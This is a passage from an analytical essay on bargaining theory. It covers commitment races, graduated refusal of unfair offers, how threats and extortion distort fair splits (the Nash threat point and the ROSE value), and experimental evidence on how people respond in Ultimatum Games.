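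Another commenter proposed a compromise in which agents ignore some of what they observe when choosing their policies but always act on the results of their own calculations. They would then have no reason to stop thinking early, and commitment races would end in a reasonable way. Soto doubted that observation and calculation can be cleanly separated. He worried more that some agents would decline to follow the rule if they expected to profit from others who did. Everyone might be happy to follow it if they were sure everyone else would, but the original problem recurs when agents decide whether to follow the rule.

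Soto argues that superintelligence wouldn't necessarily solve this problem, because greater intelligence helps most with tasks whose difficulty stays the same. As a Go player improves, it beats humans more easily, but a copy of itself is still just as hard to beat. When all the bargainers become more intelligent, they find better ways both to cooperate and to get a little more than their share. The first effect may outweigh the second, but that needs a separate argument.

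Soto shows that competent agents can clash because their beliefs differ, but he doesn't estimate how much the beliefs of real AI systems would differ, so the size of the danger remains unknown. Systems trained on similar data by similar methods might agree closely about how many others are likely to yield.

### Stubbornness in economic models

In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008), the economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen analysed two bargainers who can each try to commit before negotiating. They found that if an attempt costs a little and sometimes fails, both sides try to claim everything.

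Suppose, for example, that $10 is at stake and each attempt to commit succeeds 90% of the time. If only one side is committed, the other gives in. If neither is committed, they split the money evenly. If both are committed to incompatible demands, they get nothing.

A bargainer who foresees a $7 demand does better to make no commitment than to commit to the remaining $3. It still gets $3 if the other side's attempt to commit succeeds, and it gets $5 if the attempt fails. A bargainer who expects the other side to stay uncommitted should then claim the whole $10. A bargainer who expects the other side to claim everything will get nothing when that attempt succeeds, so it should plan for the one time in ten when the attempt fails. In that case, claiming everything itself usually brings it $10 instead of $5.

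Both sides therefore claim the full $10. There is an 81% chance that both attempts succeed, leaving both sides with nothing, and each side gets only 95 cents on average.

This result depends on uncommitted bargainers giving in. Suppose they instead used graduated refusal and accepted a demand for the whole $10 slightly less than half the time. Claiming everything would then earn slightly less than making no commitment, whatever the other side did, so neither side would have a reason to claim everything. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the race depends on someone yielding. But a bargainer who wrongly expects the other to yield will still claim everything.

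In other models, such as the one in Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), a bargainer gains merely because the other side thinks it might be stubborn. Kambe's *The chicken type and incompatible demands in bargaining* (2013) reports that in their work, and in similar work by Roger Myerson and Kambe himself, players tend to get more when others think they are more likely to be stubborn.

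In a simple version of Abreu and Gul's model, each of two equally impatient players might be a stubborn type who always holds out for $7. An ordinary player can pretend to be stubborn, but delay makes any deal worth less to both players. The longer neither gives in, the more likely each seems to be truly stubborn, and the less reason an ordinary player has to keep waiting.

Suppose player A starts with a 2% chance of being stubborn and player B with a 1% chance. In equilibrium, B gives in immediately half the time. If B doesn't, its chance of being stubborn rises to 2%, and the two wait each other out on equal terms. An ordinary A expects $5 and an ordinary B expects $3, so A's extra percentage point of reputation is worth $2. If both had started at 1%, each would expect only $3, and delay would consume most of the remaining money.

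A graduated refuser is no more likely to give in when its opponent seems more stubborn, so the opponent gains nothing from a reputation for stubbornness. However, the model allows players to drop their demands later, and if the opponent can still fall back on an even split, the refuser has to reject the $7 demand every time.

In Kambe's own model, a player may instead be a "chicken type" who yields as soon as the two demands clash. Neither player knows its own type when it makes its demand. If the demands clash and nobody yields, each pays a fixed cost to start formal bargaining, which settles on the more modest of the two demands.

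With $10 to split, a bargaining cost of 10 cents each and no chicken types, the first player demands $5.05 and the second accepts the remaining $4.95. If there is instead a 10% chance that the first player is a chicken type, who would accept even nothing, that player demands about $5.26 by Kambe's formula, and the second player demands the whole $10. One time in ten, the first player yields and gets nothing. Otherwise both players pay to bargain formally, and the first player gets its $5.26 before costs. The second player's expected payoff rises from $4.95 to about $5.17. A first player who turns out not to be a chicken type also gains, ending up with about $5.16 after costs.

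The same 10% chance has no effect if the second player is the one who might yield. If the first player demanded too much, the second would make a slightly lower demand, which would then decide the settlement. So the chance that a player will yield can lead otherwise rational players to make clashing demands, depending on who speaks first.

It also depends on how much a clash costs. Kambe notes that in Nash's demand game, where incompatible demands destroy the whole sum, a modest chance that one player will yield needn't change the outcome, because both players have too much to lose. The earlier choice between a fixed $7 demand and the fair-split policy shows a similar effect. With 5% fixed demanders and graduated refusal, a little over 5% yielders are enough to make the $7 demand profitable. If the refusers used hard refusal instead, it would take about 68%. Graduated refusal reduces the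 money lost when demands clash, which also makes it cheaper to gamble on meeting a yielder.

### Rocks and robots

Some opponents, like the 5%-Bot, can't respond to any policy. The usual example is a rock with "$9" painted on it. A responder who knows that nobody put the rock there for gain should take the $1.

So no policy is best against every opponent. If a policy always yields to a $9 rock, the rock gets $9 against it, while the policy averages at most $5 against a copy of itself because the two copies have only $10 to share. If the policy sometimes refuses, an agent that always takes the $1 does better against the rock. A responder therefore has to consider which opponents it is likely to meet.

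Arbital distinguishes natural obstacles, such as the farmer's poor field, from designed ones, such as the robot that insists on $9. Mikhail Samin's simpler advice in *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)* (2024) is to apply the same acceptance probabilities without examining the opponent's internal workings.

Against a genuine $9 rock, Samin's graduated refusal earns the responder about 56 cents on average instead of $1. Arbital's distinction saves those 44 cents, but it costs the responder $4 whenever a proposer that would have offered $5 to a responder it couldn't fool passes itself off as a rock and offers $1. On these figures, the responder should make an exception for apparent rocks only if more than 90% of them are genuine.

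Arbital's approach is better when the origin is obvious, as with a field of grain or an offer that the experimenter has capped. Samin's advice is safer when a clever opponent could have faked the origin, and it also means the responder doesn't have to investigate.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that a rock with an ultimatum has little power in practice. Either it is no more intelligent than any other rock, or a more intelligent being formed a plan and then made it, in which case others are bargaining with the maker. An agent that turns itself into a rock also gains nothing if the others commit before they look at it.

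The post also argues that agents don't have to hurry. An agent only has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment or does so much computation that others can no longer simulate it. Until then, it can think carefully about what demand is likely to be compatible with the other side's.

Two agents might still misjudge this slightly, so the post suggests a way to limit the losses from small errors. Suppose each side secretly commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each then destroys anything the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each penalty reduces the other side's share, which triggers a further penalty in return, until both sides have 47% and 6% of the pie is gone.

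The second part of the penalty deters greed. If each side only cut the other back to 49%, an agent could demand 70%, hoping to meet someone who asks for 30%, and still get 49% if it was wrong. With the full rule on both sides, an agent that demands 70% against one that demands 51% gets 28%, when it could have had 49% by demanding 49%. The other agent gets 9%. Like graduated refusal, the rule makes the loss grow with the overclaim, but here a large disagreement destroys most of the pie.

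A commenter defended refusal more directly, arguing that refusing a rock's offer punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If unfair agents often hide behind rocks, others will learn to suspect every rock and refuse its offer, and the trick will stop working. This agrees with Arbital's advice about designed robots and explains why hiding the designer doesn't help for long. The argument requires that agents considering the trick can foresee this suspicion.

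The post's author soon lost confidence in the original argument. In a note dated 13 April 2025, the author put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately and be influenced by it before committing. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and said that commitment races might remain a serious problem. The rule for dividing the pie might still prevent a small overlap from causing a disaster, but the author no longer claimed that agents could easily avoid being influenced.

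The flaw concerns an exception that a careful agent might want to add to its policy. The agent could refuse other rocks but yield to any opponent that became a rock without realizing the agent would make this exception. The exception helps the agent against such a rock, and it doesn't seem to encourage others to become rocks, because it excludes anyone who did so in response to it. Every agent therefore has some reason to add it. But if many agents do, opponents who become rocks without knowing why it works will benefit from doing so.

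Kokotajlo had raised a related problem when a commenter suggested that agents could avoid hasty commitments by attaching conditions to them. An agent deciding which exceptions to allow may realize that some opponents will threaten it whatever it does, and then write an exception that gives in to them.

In the earlier example, an agent that writes such an exception becomes a yielder towards some fixed demanders, which helps make the $7 demand profitable. The exception is harmless as long as the agent applies it only to opponents whose demand didn't depend on anyone giving in. An opponent that committed on a vague hunch that somebody would give in is much harder to classify, because it never predicted this agent's policy but might not have made the demand if everyone refused. The author came to think the commenter might be right that refusals can influence even much simpler agents. Such agents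 can't simulate a more complex mind, but they may be able to anticipate some of the simpler reasoning it relies on.

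## Does the policy also deter threats to do harm?

In the Ultimatum Game, the worst a responder can do to a greedy proposer is leave it with nothing, which is what it had before the game. A robber or blackmailer offers no gain to share, and a victim who refuses may lose far more than the amount demanded. The acceptance formula still applies, but its results are much worse for the victim.

### What counts as a threat

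Game theorists often define a threat much as Parfit did, as something that would be worse for both sides if carried out. A reader of *planecrash* pointed out that graduated refusal is a threat by this definition.

The definition covers a lot of ordinary business dealings. Suppose a company tells a supplier that it will stop buying unless the price falls by 5%. If the company has found a cheaper seller, it would leave anyway, and the supplier benefits from the warning. If the company has no alternative, leaving would hurt it too, and the supplier would do better if the company believed its messages weren't getting through. Only the second case is a threat by this definition, but in both cases the company is only withholding its own business.

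A party that threatens harm says that, unless it gets its way, it will make the other party worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other. It would have no reason to do this if it didn't hope to influence anyone. A responder that commits to refusing less than half would also have no reason to refuse except to influence others, since refusing costs it money, but its refusal only leaves the proposer where it started.

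People who deny that "I refuse less than half" is a threat usually also argue that it is fair, because both players can insist on half and get it. A robber's threat, by contrast, succeeds only if the victim ends up with less than before. One commenter saw hard refusal below a cutoff of exactly half as a borderline case, because a tiny change in the game could turn it into a demand for more than a fair share. Graduated refusal is less sensitive to such changes.

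The first condition also depends on a baseline that people may dispute. A merchant who charges a starving family a high price for food threatens only to withhold it, but someone who thinks the merchant should give the food away may well call that extortion.

### Giving in 97% of the time

Samin applies the policy to a game of Chicken. If both drivers go straight, each gets −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each 2 on average. Samin treats this as the fair outcome.

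Now suppose the other driver commits to going straight. That driver gets 5 if the threatened driver swerves and −100 if not, so the limit on the probability of swerving is (2 + 100)/(5 + 100), or 102/105. This means the threatened driver can give in about 97% of the time. The threatener then expects slightly less than 2, because the 3% chance of losing 100 outweighs the possible gain.

Under graduated refusal, the threatened driver expects about −4, which is worse than the −1 from always swerving but far better than the −100 from never swerving. If best-responders go straight against anyone who always swerves, graduated refusal does better than always swerving as long as no more than about half of opponents are fixed threateners, who ignore the policy. For hard refusal, the limit is about 3%.

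### When the damage is unequal

These figures look good because a crash hurts both drivers equally. Suppose instead that a crash costs the threatener 10 and the victim 10,000. To deter the threat, the victim can now swerve at most (2 + 10)/(5 + 10), or 80%, of the time. It must go straight the other 20%, and so expects to lose about 2,000 against an opponent who also goes straight. The policy still deters a best-responder, but if more than about one opponent in 670 goes straight regardless, the victim would do better to always swerve.

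*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on preventing dangerous threats, describes a case with no joint gain. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

Alice's fair share is what she already has, so Bob can pay with a probability just under 500/1,500, or one third. If Alice makes the threat anyway and always carries it out when he refuses, Bob expects to lose about $7,000. If pressing the button cost Alice only $50, Bob could pay less than 5% of the time and would expect to lose about $9,570. The less it costs the threatener to do the harm, the closer graduated refusal comes to hard refusal.

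The formula doesn't include the harm to the victim. If Alice could destroy twice as much for the same $500, Bob would have to refuse just as often, and each refusal would cost him twice as much.

Bob may doubt that Alice would spend $500 to punish him after he has refused. Ellsberg (1968) argued in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, that threats are usually implausible because carrying them out is costly or even irrational. The threatener has to make the threat plausible enough to work. If the harm is large enough, a small chance of it may be enough to make Bob pay. If he simply compared his losses, he would pay $1,000 once he thought there was more than a 10% chance of losing $10,000.

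Bluffing also lowers the acceptance limit. If Alice presses the button only half the time after a refusal, the refusal costs her $250 on average, and Bob can pay at most one time in five. If she never presses it, she loses nothing when Bob refuses, so any chance of payment makes the threat profitable.

The limit is also zero if Alice loses nothing by carrying out the threat. Bob can remove her profit by always refusing, but she still loses nothing by making the threat, so his policy gives her no reason to refrain. If she enjoys pressing the button, no acceptance probability will deter her. By the definition above, she isn't making a threat, since she would press the button even with no hope of influencing anyone. Bob might pay her not to press it, but that would reward others for acquiring the same taste or pretending to have it.

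### When the victim doesn't know the threatener's payoffs

To set the probability, the victim has to know what the threatener would gain from a concession and lose from a refusal. Samin advises a victim who knows nothing about these payoffs to refuse outright. A victim with some information can give in sometimes, with a probability low enough that the threatener is certain not to gain on average.

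Always refusing deters every threatener that any acceptance rate could deter, but it leads to large losses when deterrence fails. Suppose a driver in Samin's game would lose 100 in a crash. One opponent in ten goes straight whatever the driver's policy is. The others choose their best response to that policy. Half of them would lose 100 in a crash and half would lose only 10, but the driver can't tell which is which.

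| Driver's policy | Best-responders it deters | Driver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | None | −1 |
| Swerve just under 97% of the time | Those who would lose 100 | about −1.2 |
| Swerve just under 80% of the time | All | about −0.3 |
| Never swerve | All | −8.2 |

Samin's advice for partial information works best here. The driver assumes it is facing the possible opponent with the least to lose, and chooses the 80% limit. Refusing outright does much worse than always giving in. So a driver who can estimate even roughly the least an opponent would lose in a crash should use that estimate.

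A threatener can exploit this by exaggerating how much a refusal would hurt it. If an opponent who would lose only 10 persuades the driver that it would lose 100, the driver swerves about 97% of the time, and the opponent's expected payoff rises from 2 to about 4.6. Samin's rule protects the driver only if the driver can check such claims or ignores them.

### How a threat can change the fair split

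So far, Alice's fair share has been the money she already had. But the usual methods for finding a fair split start from what each side would get without an agreement, and a threatener can change those amounts.

If two players can get *V* together, or *a* and *b* separately, the Shapley value gives the first player (*V* + *a* − *b*)/2. The first player therefore gains by lowering its own separate payoff *a*, as long as this lowers the other player's payoff *b* by more.

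Alice and Bob have $20,000 between them. If Alice will press the button unless they agree, without an agreement she has $9,500 and Bob has nothing. Her "fair" share is then (20,000 + 9,500)/2, or $14,750, so Bob should pay her $4,750. If he accepted that calculation, graduated refusal wouldn't protect him, because her demand for $1,000 would be less than the "fair" payment.

This result follows the theory in Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), which extended his earlier work on bargaining to situations where threats matter. Each player first chooses a threat, which is what it will do if they don't agree. The players then receive the Nash solution calculated from those threats. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Nash showed that his two-player game has exactly one such threat point, and he also derived it from axioms.

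*Pay for Intersection Priority* (2020), a paper about connected vehicles that pay each other for right of way, gives a simple version for players who can exchange money. Each player gets half of the total, plus or minus half of the difference between their payoffs at the threat point. Each player therefore chooses the threat that shifts this difference most in its favour, so choosing threats is a zero-sum game.

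In Samin's Chicken, Nash's solution gives each driver 2 when both would lose 100 in a crash. When one would lose 10 and the other 10,000, the first gets 5 and the second gets −1, as if the second always swerved. Nobody crashes, and Alice never presses her button, because the solution gives the threatener everything they demand.

Bob could instead use as his baseline what the players would do if neither was trying to influence the other. In that baseline, Alice would leave the button alone, and Bob would owe her nothing. The fair-split policy can resist her threat only if Bob uses a baseline of this kind, which may be hard to find in more complicated games.

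### The ROSE value

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, part of a series of posts on bargaining, examines the CoCo value, a method with the same weakness. The method divides the players into two coalitions, each of which tries to maximize its own total payoff minus the other's, so a player can gain by inventing better ways to hurt the others. The series then proposes the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value instead.

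For two players who can pay each other, the ROSE value is the average of two results, one calculated with each player going first. The first player chooses an action, expecting the second to do whatever is best for itself. The first can then pay the second just enough to get it to maximize their total payoff instead, and can claim the rest of that total. The second player guarantees the first the amount it could claim, proposes the best outcome available to them both, and keeps what is left.

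Suppose Alice goes first. If she doesn't press the button, the total is $20,000 and Bob can get $10,000 by himself, so she can claim $10,000. If she presses it, Bob can get nothing by himself, but the total falls to $9,500, so she can claim only $9,500. She therefore doesn't press it, and Bob gets the other $10,000. If Bob goes first, Alice can get $10,000 by herself, so they again get $10,000 each. Each therefore averages $10,000 across the two orders, and Bob pays nothing.

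If pressing the button cost Alice $500 but gave her pleasure she valued at $1,000, she could claim $10,500 in either order. Bob would then pay her the $500 she gives up by not pressing it. In Samin's Chicken, the ROSE value gives each driver 2, whether each would lose 100 in a crash or one would lose 10 and the other 10,000.

The method guarantees each player at least what it could secure no matter how the others play, and the players' shares always add up to the largest total available. Adding buttons that let a player destroy another's payoff at no cost to itself doesn't change anyone's share.

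This last guarantee covers only buttons that do the same damage whatever the victim does. Suppose Bob can do a job that earns him $10, or one that earns Alice $8 and him nothing. The ROSE value gives Bob $10 and Alice nothing. Suppose Alice can also set a free trap that destroys Bob's earnings only if he works for himself. If Alice goes first, she can set the trap and claim $8, leaving Bob $2. If Bob goes first, he still gets $10. On average, Alice now gets $4 instead of nothing.

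If the trap cost Bob another $1,000, her ROSE value would still be $4, whereas Nash's rule would raise her payoff from $5 to $9. The ROSE value still rewards some threats, but the reward depends on what the threatener could get from the victim's compliance and doesn't grow with the damage. Its inventor later reported a successor that avoids the problem with conditional threats, though much of the work on it remained unfinished.

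A reader raised a different objection, asking how an honest baker could make a living under the ROSE value. If a baker has already made some bread and can only give it to Alice or throw it away, the ROSE value has her pay one cent for it, because the baker gains nothing by throwing it away. The reader's answer was that the two should negotiate before the baker buys the ingredients. But if the sale needs both parties' agreement, the ROSE value gives the usual price, halfway between their valuations. The price therefore depends on whether the baker's refusal counts as a threat or as part of the bargaining, which is the old problem of distinguishing harm from a refusal to share.

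The mathematical argument for ROSE is also incomplete. For the simplest case, where one player can only pay and the other can only act, its inventor proved that no other solution meets a short list of attractive conditions, but no equally convincing proof exists for two players in general. Without transferable money, a bargain can have several ROSE solutions, and the players may disagree about which to use.

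Even a perfect solution wouldn't stop Alice from pressing the button. It would give Bob a value of *F* that her threat couldn't distort, but he would still need a policy of refusing demands above *F* so that making them is unprofitable.

### Taxes and punishment

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people commonly understand coercion to include using power to gain advantages and to punish those who don't comply. States have this kind of power, and a reader of Samin's post asked whether citizens should therefore treat taxes as a threat and sometimes refuse to pay.

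Suppose the state demands $1,000, a citizen thinks $800 would be fair, and prosecuting the citizen costs the state $20,000. Under the formula, the citizen can pay about 99% of the time. Even a citizen who thinks all taxation is theft can pay about 95% of the time. But the reader doubted that such rare refusals would help, because the state is much stronger and almost everyone else pays.

If prosecuting one citizen persuades thirty others to pay $1,000 each, the state makes a net gain of $10,000 from the refusal. That is more than the tax itself, so no single citizen can deter the state by refusing to pay. Citizens could deter it only by refusing together.

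Samin replied that taxes are somewhat like threats but not clearly unfair, since people want others to pay for a government that works. He added that those who object can leave the country, but this is a weak answer for Americans because the United States taxes its citizens even when they live abroad. His first reply is stronger, because a citizen following the policy would always pay a tax that is no more than their fair share of the cost.

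Criminal punishment raises a similar question. Locking up a violent person makes sense even if it deters nobody, because it prevents further attacks, but a state that tortures tax evaders gains nothing unless fear makes others pay. Samin argues that punishment intended only to deter wouldn't work on smarter agents. A commenter answered that a smart person should still take the threat of punishment seriously, because the state has an interest in making an example of offenders. The commenter added that a smarter population should be able to make punishment work at least as well as ours does. Samin replied that a society of smart people would overthrow a government that made unfair threats.

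Finkelstein (2022), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, considers the same kind of reasoning in policing. Suppose the police catch more suspects when they are allowed to carry out threats of deadly force than when they are only allowed to make them. The force may then seem justified by its effect on other potential wrongdoers, even if nothing could justify it against the particular suspect.

The fair-split policy relies on similar reasoning. A responder that turns down $4 after deterrence has failed accepts the loss to deter others from making the same demand. Anyone who defends that refusal can't object to a punishment merely because it comes too late to prevent the crime, though they can still object that the law is unfair or that the punishment does too much harm.

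### Does raw power matter more than bargaining skill?

One critic said Yudkowsky's fiction ignores power, since we should expect unfair outcomes when agents with different goals start from different positions. Another commenter replied that a decision theory would have little point if it didn't let an agent hold out for fairness against a stronger opponent.

Whether the weaker side can hold out for an even split depends on what the stronger side could take by force. Suppose two sides dispute $10, and the stronger would win a fight 90% of the time. Fighting costs each side $1, so the stronger side expects to net $8 from a fight and the weaker side $0. If the weaker side thinks $5 each is fair, it can't deter a $9 demand, because refusing leads to a fight, which the stronger side prefers to an even split. The two sides can bargain only over the $2 they save by not fighting. Splitting that evenly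 gives the stronger side $9 and the weaker side $1.

In this case the critic is right. But if fighting cost the stronger side $5, it would expect only $4 from a fight. The weaker side could then accept a $9 demand with a probability just under (5 − 4)/(9 − 4), or one in five, and the stronger side would expect less from demanding $9 than from taking a fair $5. Refusal deters the demand only if a fight costs the stronger side more than $4. A weaker party in this position gains more by raising that cost, for example by finding allies, than by adjusting its acceptance rate.

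## What do people do in experiments when they can commit?

Responders in an ordinary Ultimatum Game have no way to commit, but they often refuse low offers. In *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, Calvillo and Burgeno (2015) showed each of 306 Californian students 20 ways to split $10, with four offers at each whole-dollar amount from $1 to $5. The human acceptance rates that Arbital discusses come from this experiment.

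The students also took a Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. (For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10.) The high scorers in the table are the 96 students who got at least five of the 17 questions right. Their acceptance rates are Arbital's readings from a graph. The second column gives the highest acceptance rate that graduated refusal would allow.

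| Offer | Graduated refusal's limit | All students accept | Proposer expects | High scorers accept | Proposer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 |
| $2 | 63% | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 |
| $1 | 56% | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 |

A proposer facing these students would clearly lose by offering $3 or less. Offering $4 earns $4.74 on average, six cents less than an even split, but the standard error of that average is about 12 cents, so the two offers might earn the same. Against the high scorers, a proposer gains 57 cents by offering $4 instead of $5, so their refusals don't deter a mildly unfair demand. They refuse the $4 offer 8% of the time and would have to refuse it about 18% of the time to remove the gain.

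Below $4, the students were much harsher than they needed to be. Arbital suggests that people may be giving the proposer roughly what the proposer tried to give them. This fits the offers of $3 and $2 well, which earn the proposer $3.15 and $2.16 on average, but fits those of $4 and $1 less well.

Individual students probably weren't randomizing, even though the falling acceptance rates look like graduated refusal. If every student had accepted each of the four $3 offers with a probability of 45%, the students' personal acceptance rates would have had a standard deviation of about 0.25. If 45% of them had accepted all four and the rest none, it would have been about 0.50. The actual figure was 0.42, so most students seem to have had a fairly firm cutoff of their own. A proposer who meets a random stranger faces the same odds from a group of hard refusers with different cutoffs as from one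 responder who randomizes.

Acceptance rates also depend on the setting. In an earlier study with 184 students from the same pool, Calvillo and Burgeno presented a single offer of $2, and 54% accepted it, twice the rate in the later study. At that rate, a proposer offering $2 would expect $4.34, still less than an even split would bring. Both studies paid only a few randomly chosen students, so most refusals cost nothing.

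### How well do refusals deter elsewhere?

Belgian students were about as harsh. In *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making*, De Neys, Novitskiy and colleagues (2011) found that 403 students accepted 98% of even splits of €10, but only 45% of €3 offers, 17% of €2 offers and 11% of €1 offers. Offering €3 would therefore earn the proposer €3.15 on average, against €4.90 for an even split. The researchers didn't test €4 offers, where deterrence is weakest.

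In some groups an even split isn't the proposer's best offer. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, a section of an online economics textbook, compares Kenyan farmers with American students, using data that Joseph Henrich and colleagues published in 2006. The farmers rejected 48% of offers of 30% of the money, but only 4% of offers of 40%. A proposer who offered 40% could therefore expect about 58% of the money. (The textbook elsewhere puts acceptance of this offer at 89%, which would give the proposer 53%.)

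The American students were far more lenient. They accepted 60% of the offers of 10%, so proposers who made that offer earned 54% of the money on average. Those who offered 30% earned about 60%. Every unfair offer in the experiment except an offer of nothing paid the proposer better than an even split.

The farmers most often offered 40% and the students 30%, in each case the offer that paid best, so proposers in both groups seem to have known roughly what responders would accept. Proposers asked for less where responders refused more, as we would expect if refusals deter greedy offers. But CORE Econ points out that proposers and responders came from the same communities, so the farmers may have offered more because they shared the responders' dislike of inequality. Among rural Missourians, who rejected low offers even more often than the farmers did, almost every proposer offered half.

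People also refuse less often when a refusal can't achieve much. Arbital's finding about proposers whom the experimenter barred from offering more than $2 comes from Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003). CORE Econ describes a later experiment in which two responders received the same offer and the proposer got a deal if either accepted, so a responder who refused might only hand the deal to the other. Each responder rejected fewer offers than in the ordinary game, and the average accepted offer fell from 43% of the money to 26%.

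### Is refusing a considered choice?

Careful thinkers refuse low offers less often than other people. Calvillo and Burgeno found a small positive correlation between reflection scores and accepting offers, about 0.15 in both studies, and De Neys and colleagues found one of 0.27. We might expect the opposite if people refused low offers because they had worked out that refusing was a good policy. Both teams think that low offers make people angry and that some people are better at overriding the urge to refuse.

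Other evidence is mixed. Calvillo and Burgeno cite experiments in which responders rejected more unfair offers under time pressure and accepted more after a ten-minute delay. But they also cite an experiment in which participants accepted more unfair offers when researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt a brain region involved in self-control, as if refusing took effort.

The correlations are too small to be conclusive, but they fit causal decision theory, under which a responder should take a $2 offer once it has been made. So people's refusals may deter greedy proposers without anyone refusing for that purpose.

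### What do responders commit to?

Chlaß and Miettinen let responders bind themselves in their €12 game, in which the proposer gets €2 and the responder nothing if they fail to agree. The 288 participants, all students in Jena, kept the same role for 16 rounds and never met the same partner twice. In a third of the sessions nobody could make a visible commitment, in a third only the responder could, and in a third both players committed at the same time. Commitments cost nothing and couldn't be revoked.

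In theory the responder should commit to €10 in both commitment games, but no responder did. Their commitments clustered at €6, an equal split of the whole sum, and the researchers estimate that they averaged about €6.45. That estimate is probably a little high, because the method treats a commitment of €6 as lying anywhere between €6 and €6.99.

Proposers in the ordinary game face the same incentives with the roles reversed, but they demanded much more than responders who could commit. By the later rounds, about 80% of proposers asked for more than half. When only responders could commit, about 80% of the experienced ones asked for €5 or €6. The gap grew with practice because proposers raised their demands about three times as fast as responders raised their commitments.

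The next table compares the theoretical payoffs with the researchers' estimates for the last round, when participants had had time to learn.

| Who can commit | Proposer, theory | Proposer, estimate | Responder, theory | Responder, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €12 | €5.91 | €0 | €3.63 |
| Responder only | €2 | €5.73 | €10 | €5.94 |
| Both | €2 | €6.12 | €10 | €6.05 |

(The last row adds up to slightly more than €12 because the figures come from a statistical model.)

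By the end, responders earned about €2.30 more when they could commit, while proposers lost almost nothing. The extra money came from deals that would otherwise have failed. The payoffs imply that roughly a quarter of late-round encounters in the ordinary game ended without agreement, because proposers kept making offers that some responders refused. When the responder made a visible commitment, the proposer knew what the responder would accept. The estimated chance of agreement was 21 percentage points higher when responders could commit and 26 points higher when both players could, which brought it close to 100%.

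When only responders could commit, Chlaß and Miettinen found no significant difference between what responders and proposers earned over all 16 rounds. Their payoff analysis therefore doesn't support the claim in their conclusion that responders earned more.

When both players could commit, proposers also committed to half, although they should have held back and matched whatever the responder insisted on. By the last round, their commitments were indistinguishable from the responders', and almost everyone in either role asked for €5 or €6. Responders were slightly more cautious than when they alone could commit, asking for about 34 cents less. Each side committed without seeing the other's commitment, which is when a commitment race should end in a crash, but practised players almost never crashed.

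That was easier because the players had 16 rounds to learn what others in the room were doing and could all see one obvious number to settle on, €6. Giving the responder €5 was also defensible, because a player who counted the proposer's €2 as an outside option would have split the remaining €10 equally. Most people ignored the €2 and chose €6.

### Why did responders stop at half?

A simple preference for equality would explain the responders who commit to €6, but not why proposers with the same opportunity ask for so much more. Random mistakes that become rarer as they become more costly can explain the responders' restraint, but some proposers committed even when they had nothing to gain, which such mistakes can't explain.

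Chlaß and Miettinen prefer an explanation based on reciprocity, in which a player puts some weight on the other's money. The weight is positive if the other's move leaves the player able to get more than €6, and negative if it leaves less than €6. A player with a negative weight is willing to give up money to hurt the other.

The researchers say a weight of two thirds fits their data quite well. A responder who commits to €7 leaves the proposer at most €5. At that weight, agreeing is worth 5 − ⅔ × 7, or about 0.33, to the proposer, while no deal is worth the full €2. The proposer prefers no deal, so the responder does best to ask for €6. In the ordinary game, a responder offered €4 is indifferent between accepting and rejecting, because 4 − ⅔ × 8 and 0 − ⅔ × 2 both come to about −1.33. The proposer can therefore keep €8.

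The difference between the two roles comes entirely from the €2 that proposers receive if the deal fails. Under the same model, if a failed deal left both players with nothing, a responder could commit to €7.20 and a proposer could keep €7.20. So responders may have shown restraint in large part because proposers had something to fall back on. An experiment with equal fallback payoffs would test this directly.

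The researchers also suggest that people care about how many options each side has. A proposer can choose among a dozen divisions while a responder can only say yes or no, and a commitment reduces this inequality by removing some of the proposer's options. Participants took a moral reasoning test after the bargaining. Responders who relied more on ideas of equal rights insisted on larger shares in the ordinary game, but this link disappeared in the commitment games. That fits the explanation, though the analysis relates behaviour to many personal traits, so some links could appear by chance.

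The statistical evidence is also limited, because there were only three sessions of each kind and only the first round gives fully independent observations. After that, players' choices reflect what they learned from earlier partners. But the main differences in responders' behaviour did appear in the first round. Chlaß and Miettinen published the study in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization* in January 2026 with the same main findings.

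The most important limit for the fair-split policy is that participants in this game could commit only to a cutoff. They could practise hard refusal but not graduated refusal, and because nearly everyone agreed on half, hard refusal wasted almost nothing.

### Commitments that can be undone

Real commitments are usually less binding. In *Pre-commitment in bargaining with endogenous credibility* (2024), Chen, Wang and Zong let responders choose both a minimum offer and a penalty for accepting less, and showed both to the proposer. Suppose a responder announces a minimum of $6 and a penalty of $2. The announcement is partly a bluff, because if the proposer offers $4, the responder can accept, pay the penalty and keep $2. With a penalty of $6, the responder would lose $2 by accepting the same offer.

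Chlaß and Miettinen report that proposers conceded more to commitments that really bound the responder, yet responders often chose the weaker kind. It also made no difference to responders whether they would learn of the proposer's commitment before making their own. People who ignore the other side's commitments in this way aren't racing to commit first, although the two sides may still make incompatible commitments.

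A player can also commit by letting someone else decide. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) let players in an Ultimatum Game hire a delegate and set the delegate's pay. A responder could promise to pay the delegate only for getting a very large share of the money, which would leave the delegate no reason to accept less. In theory, a proposer who saw this contract would offer the responder nearly everything.

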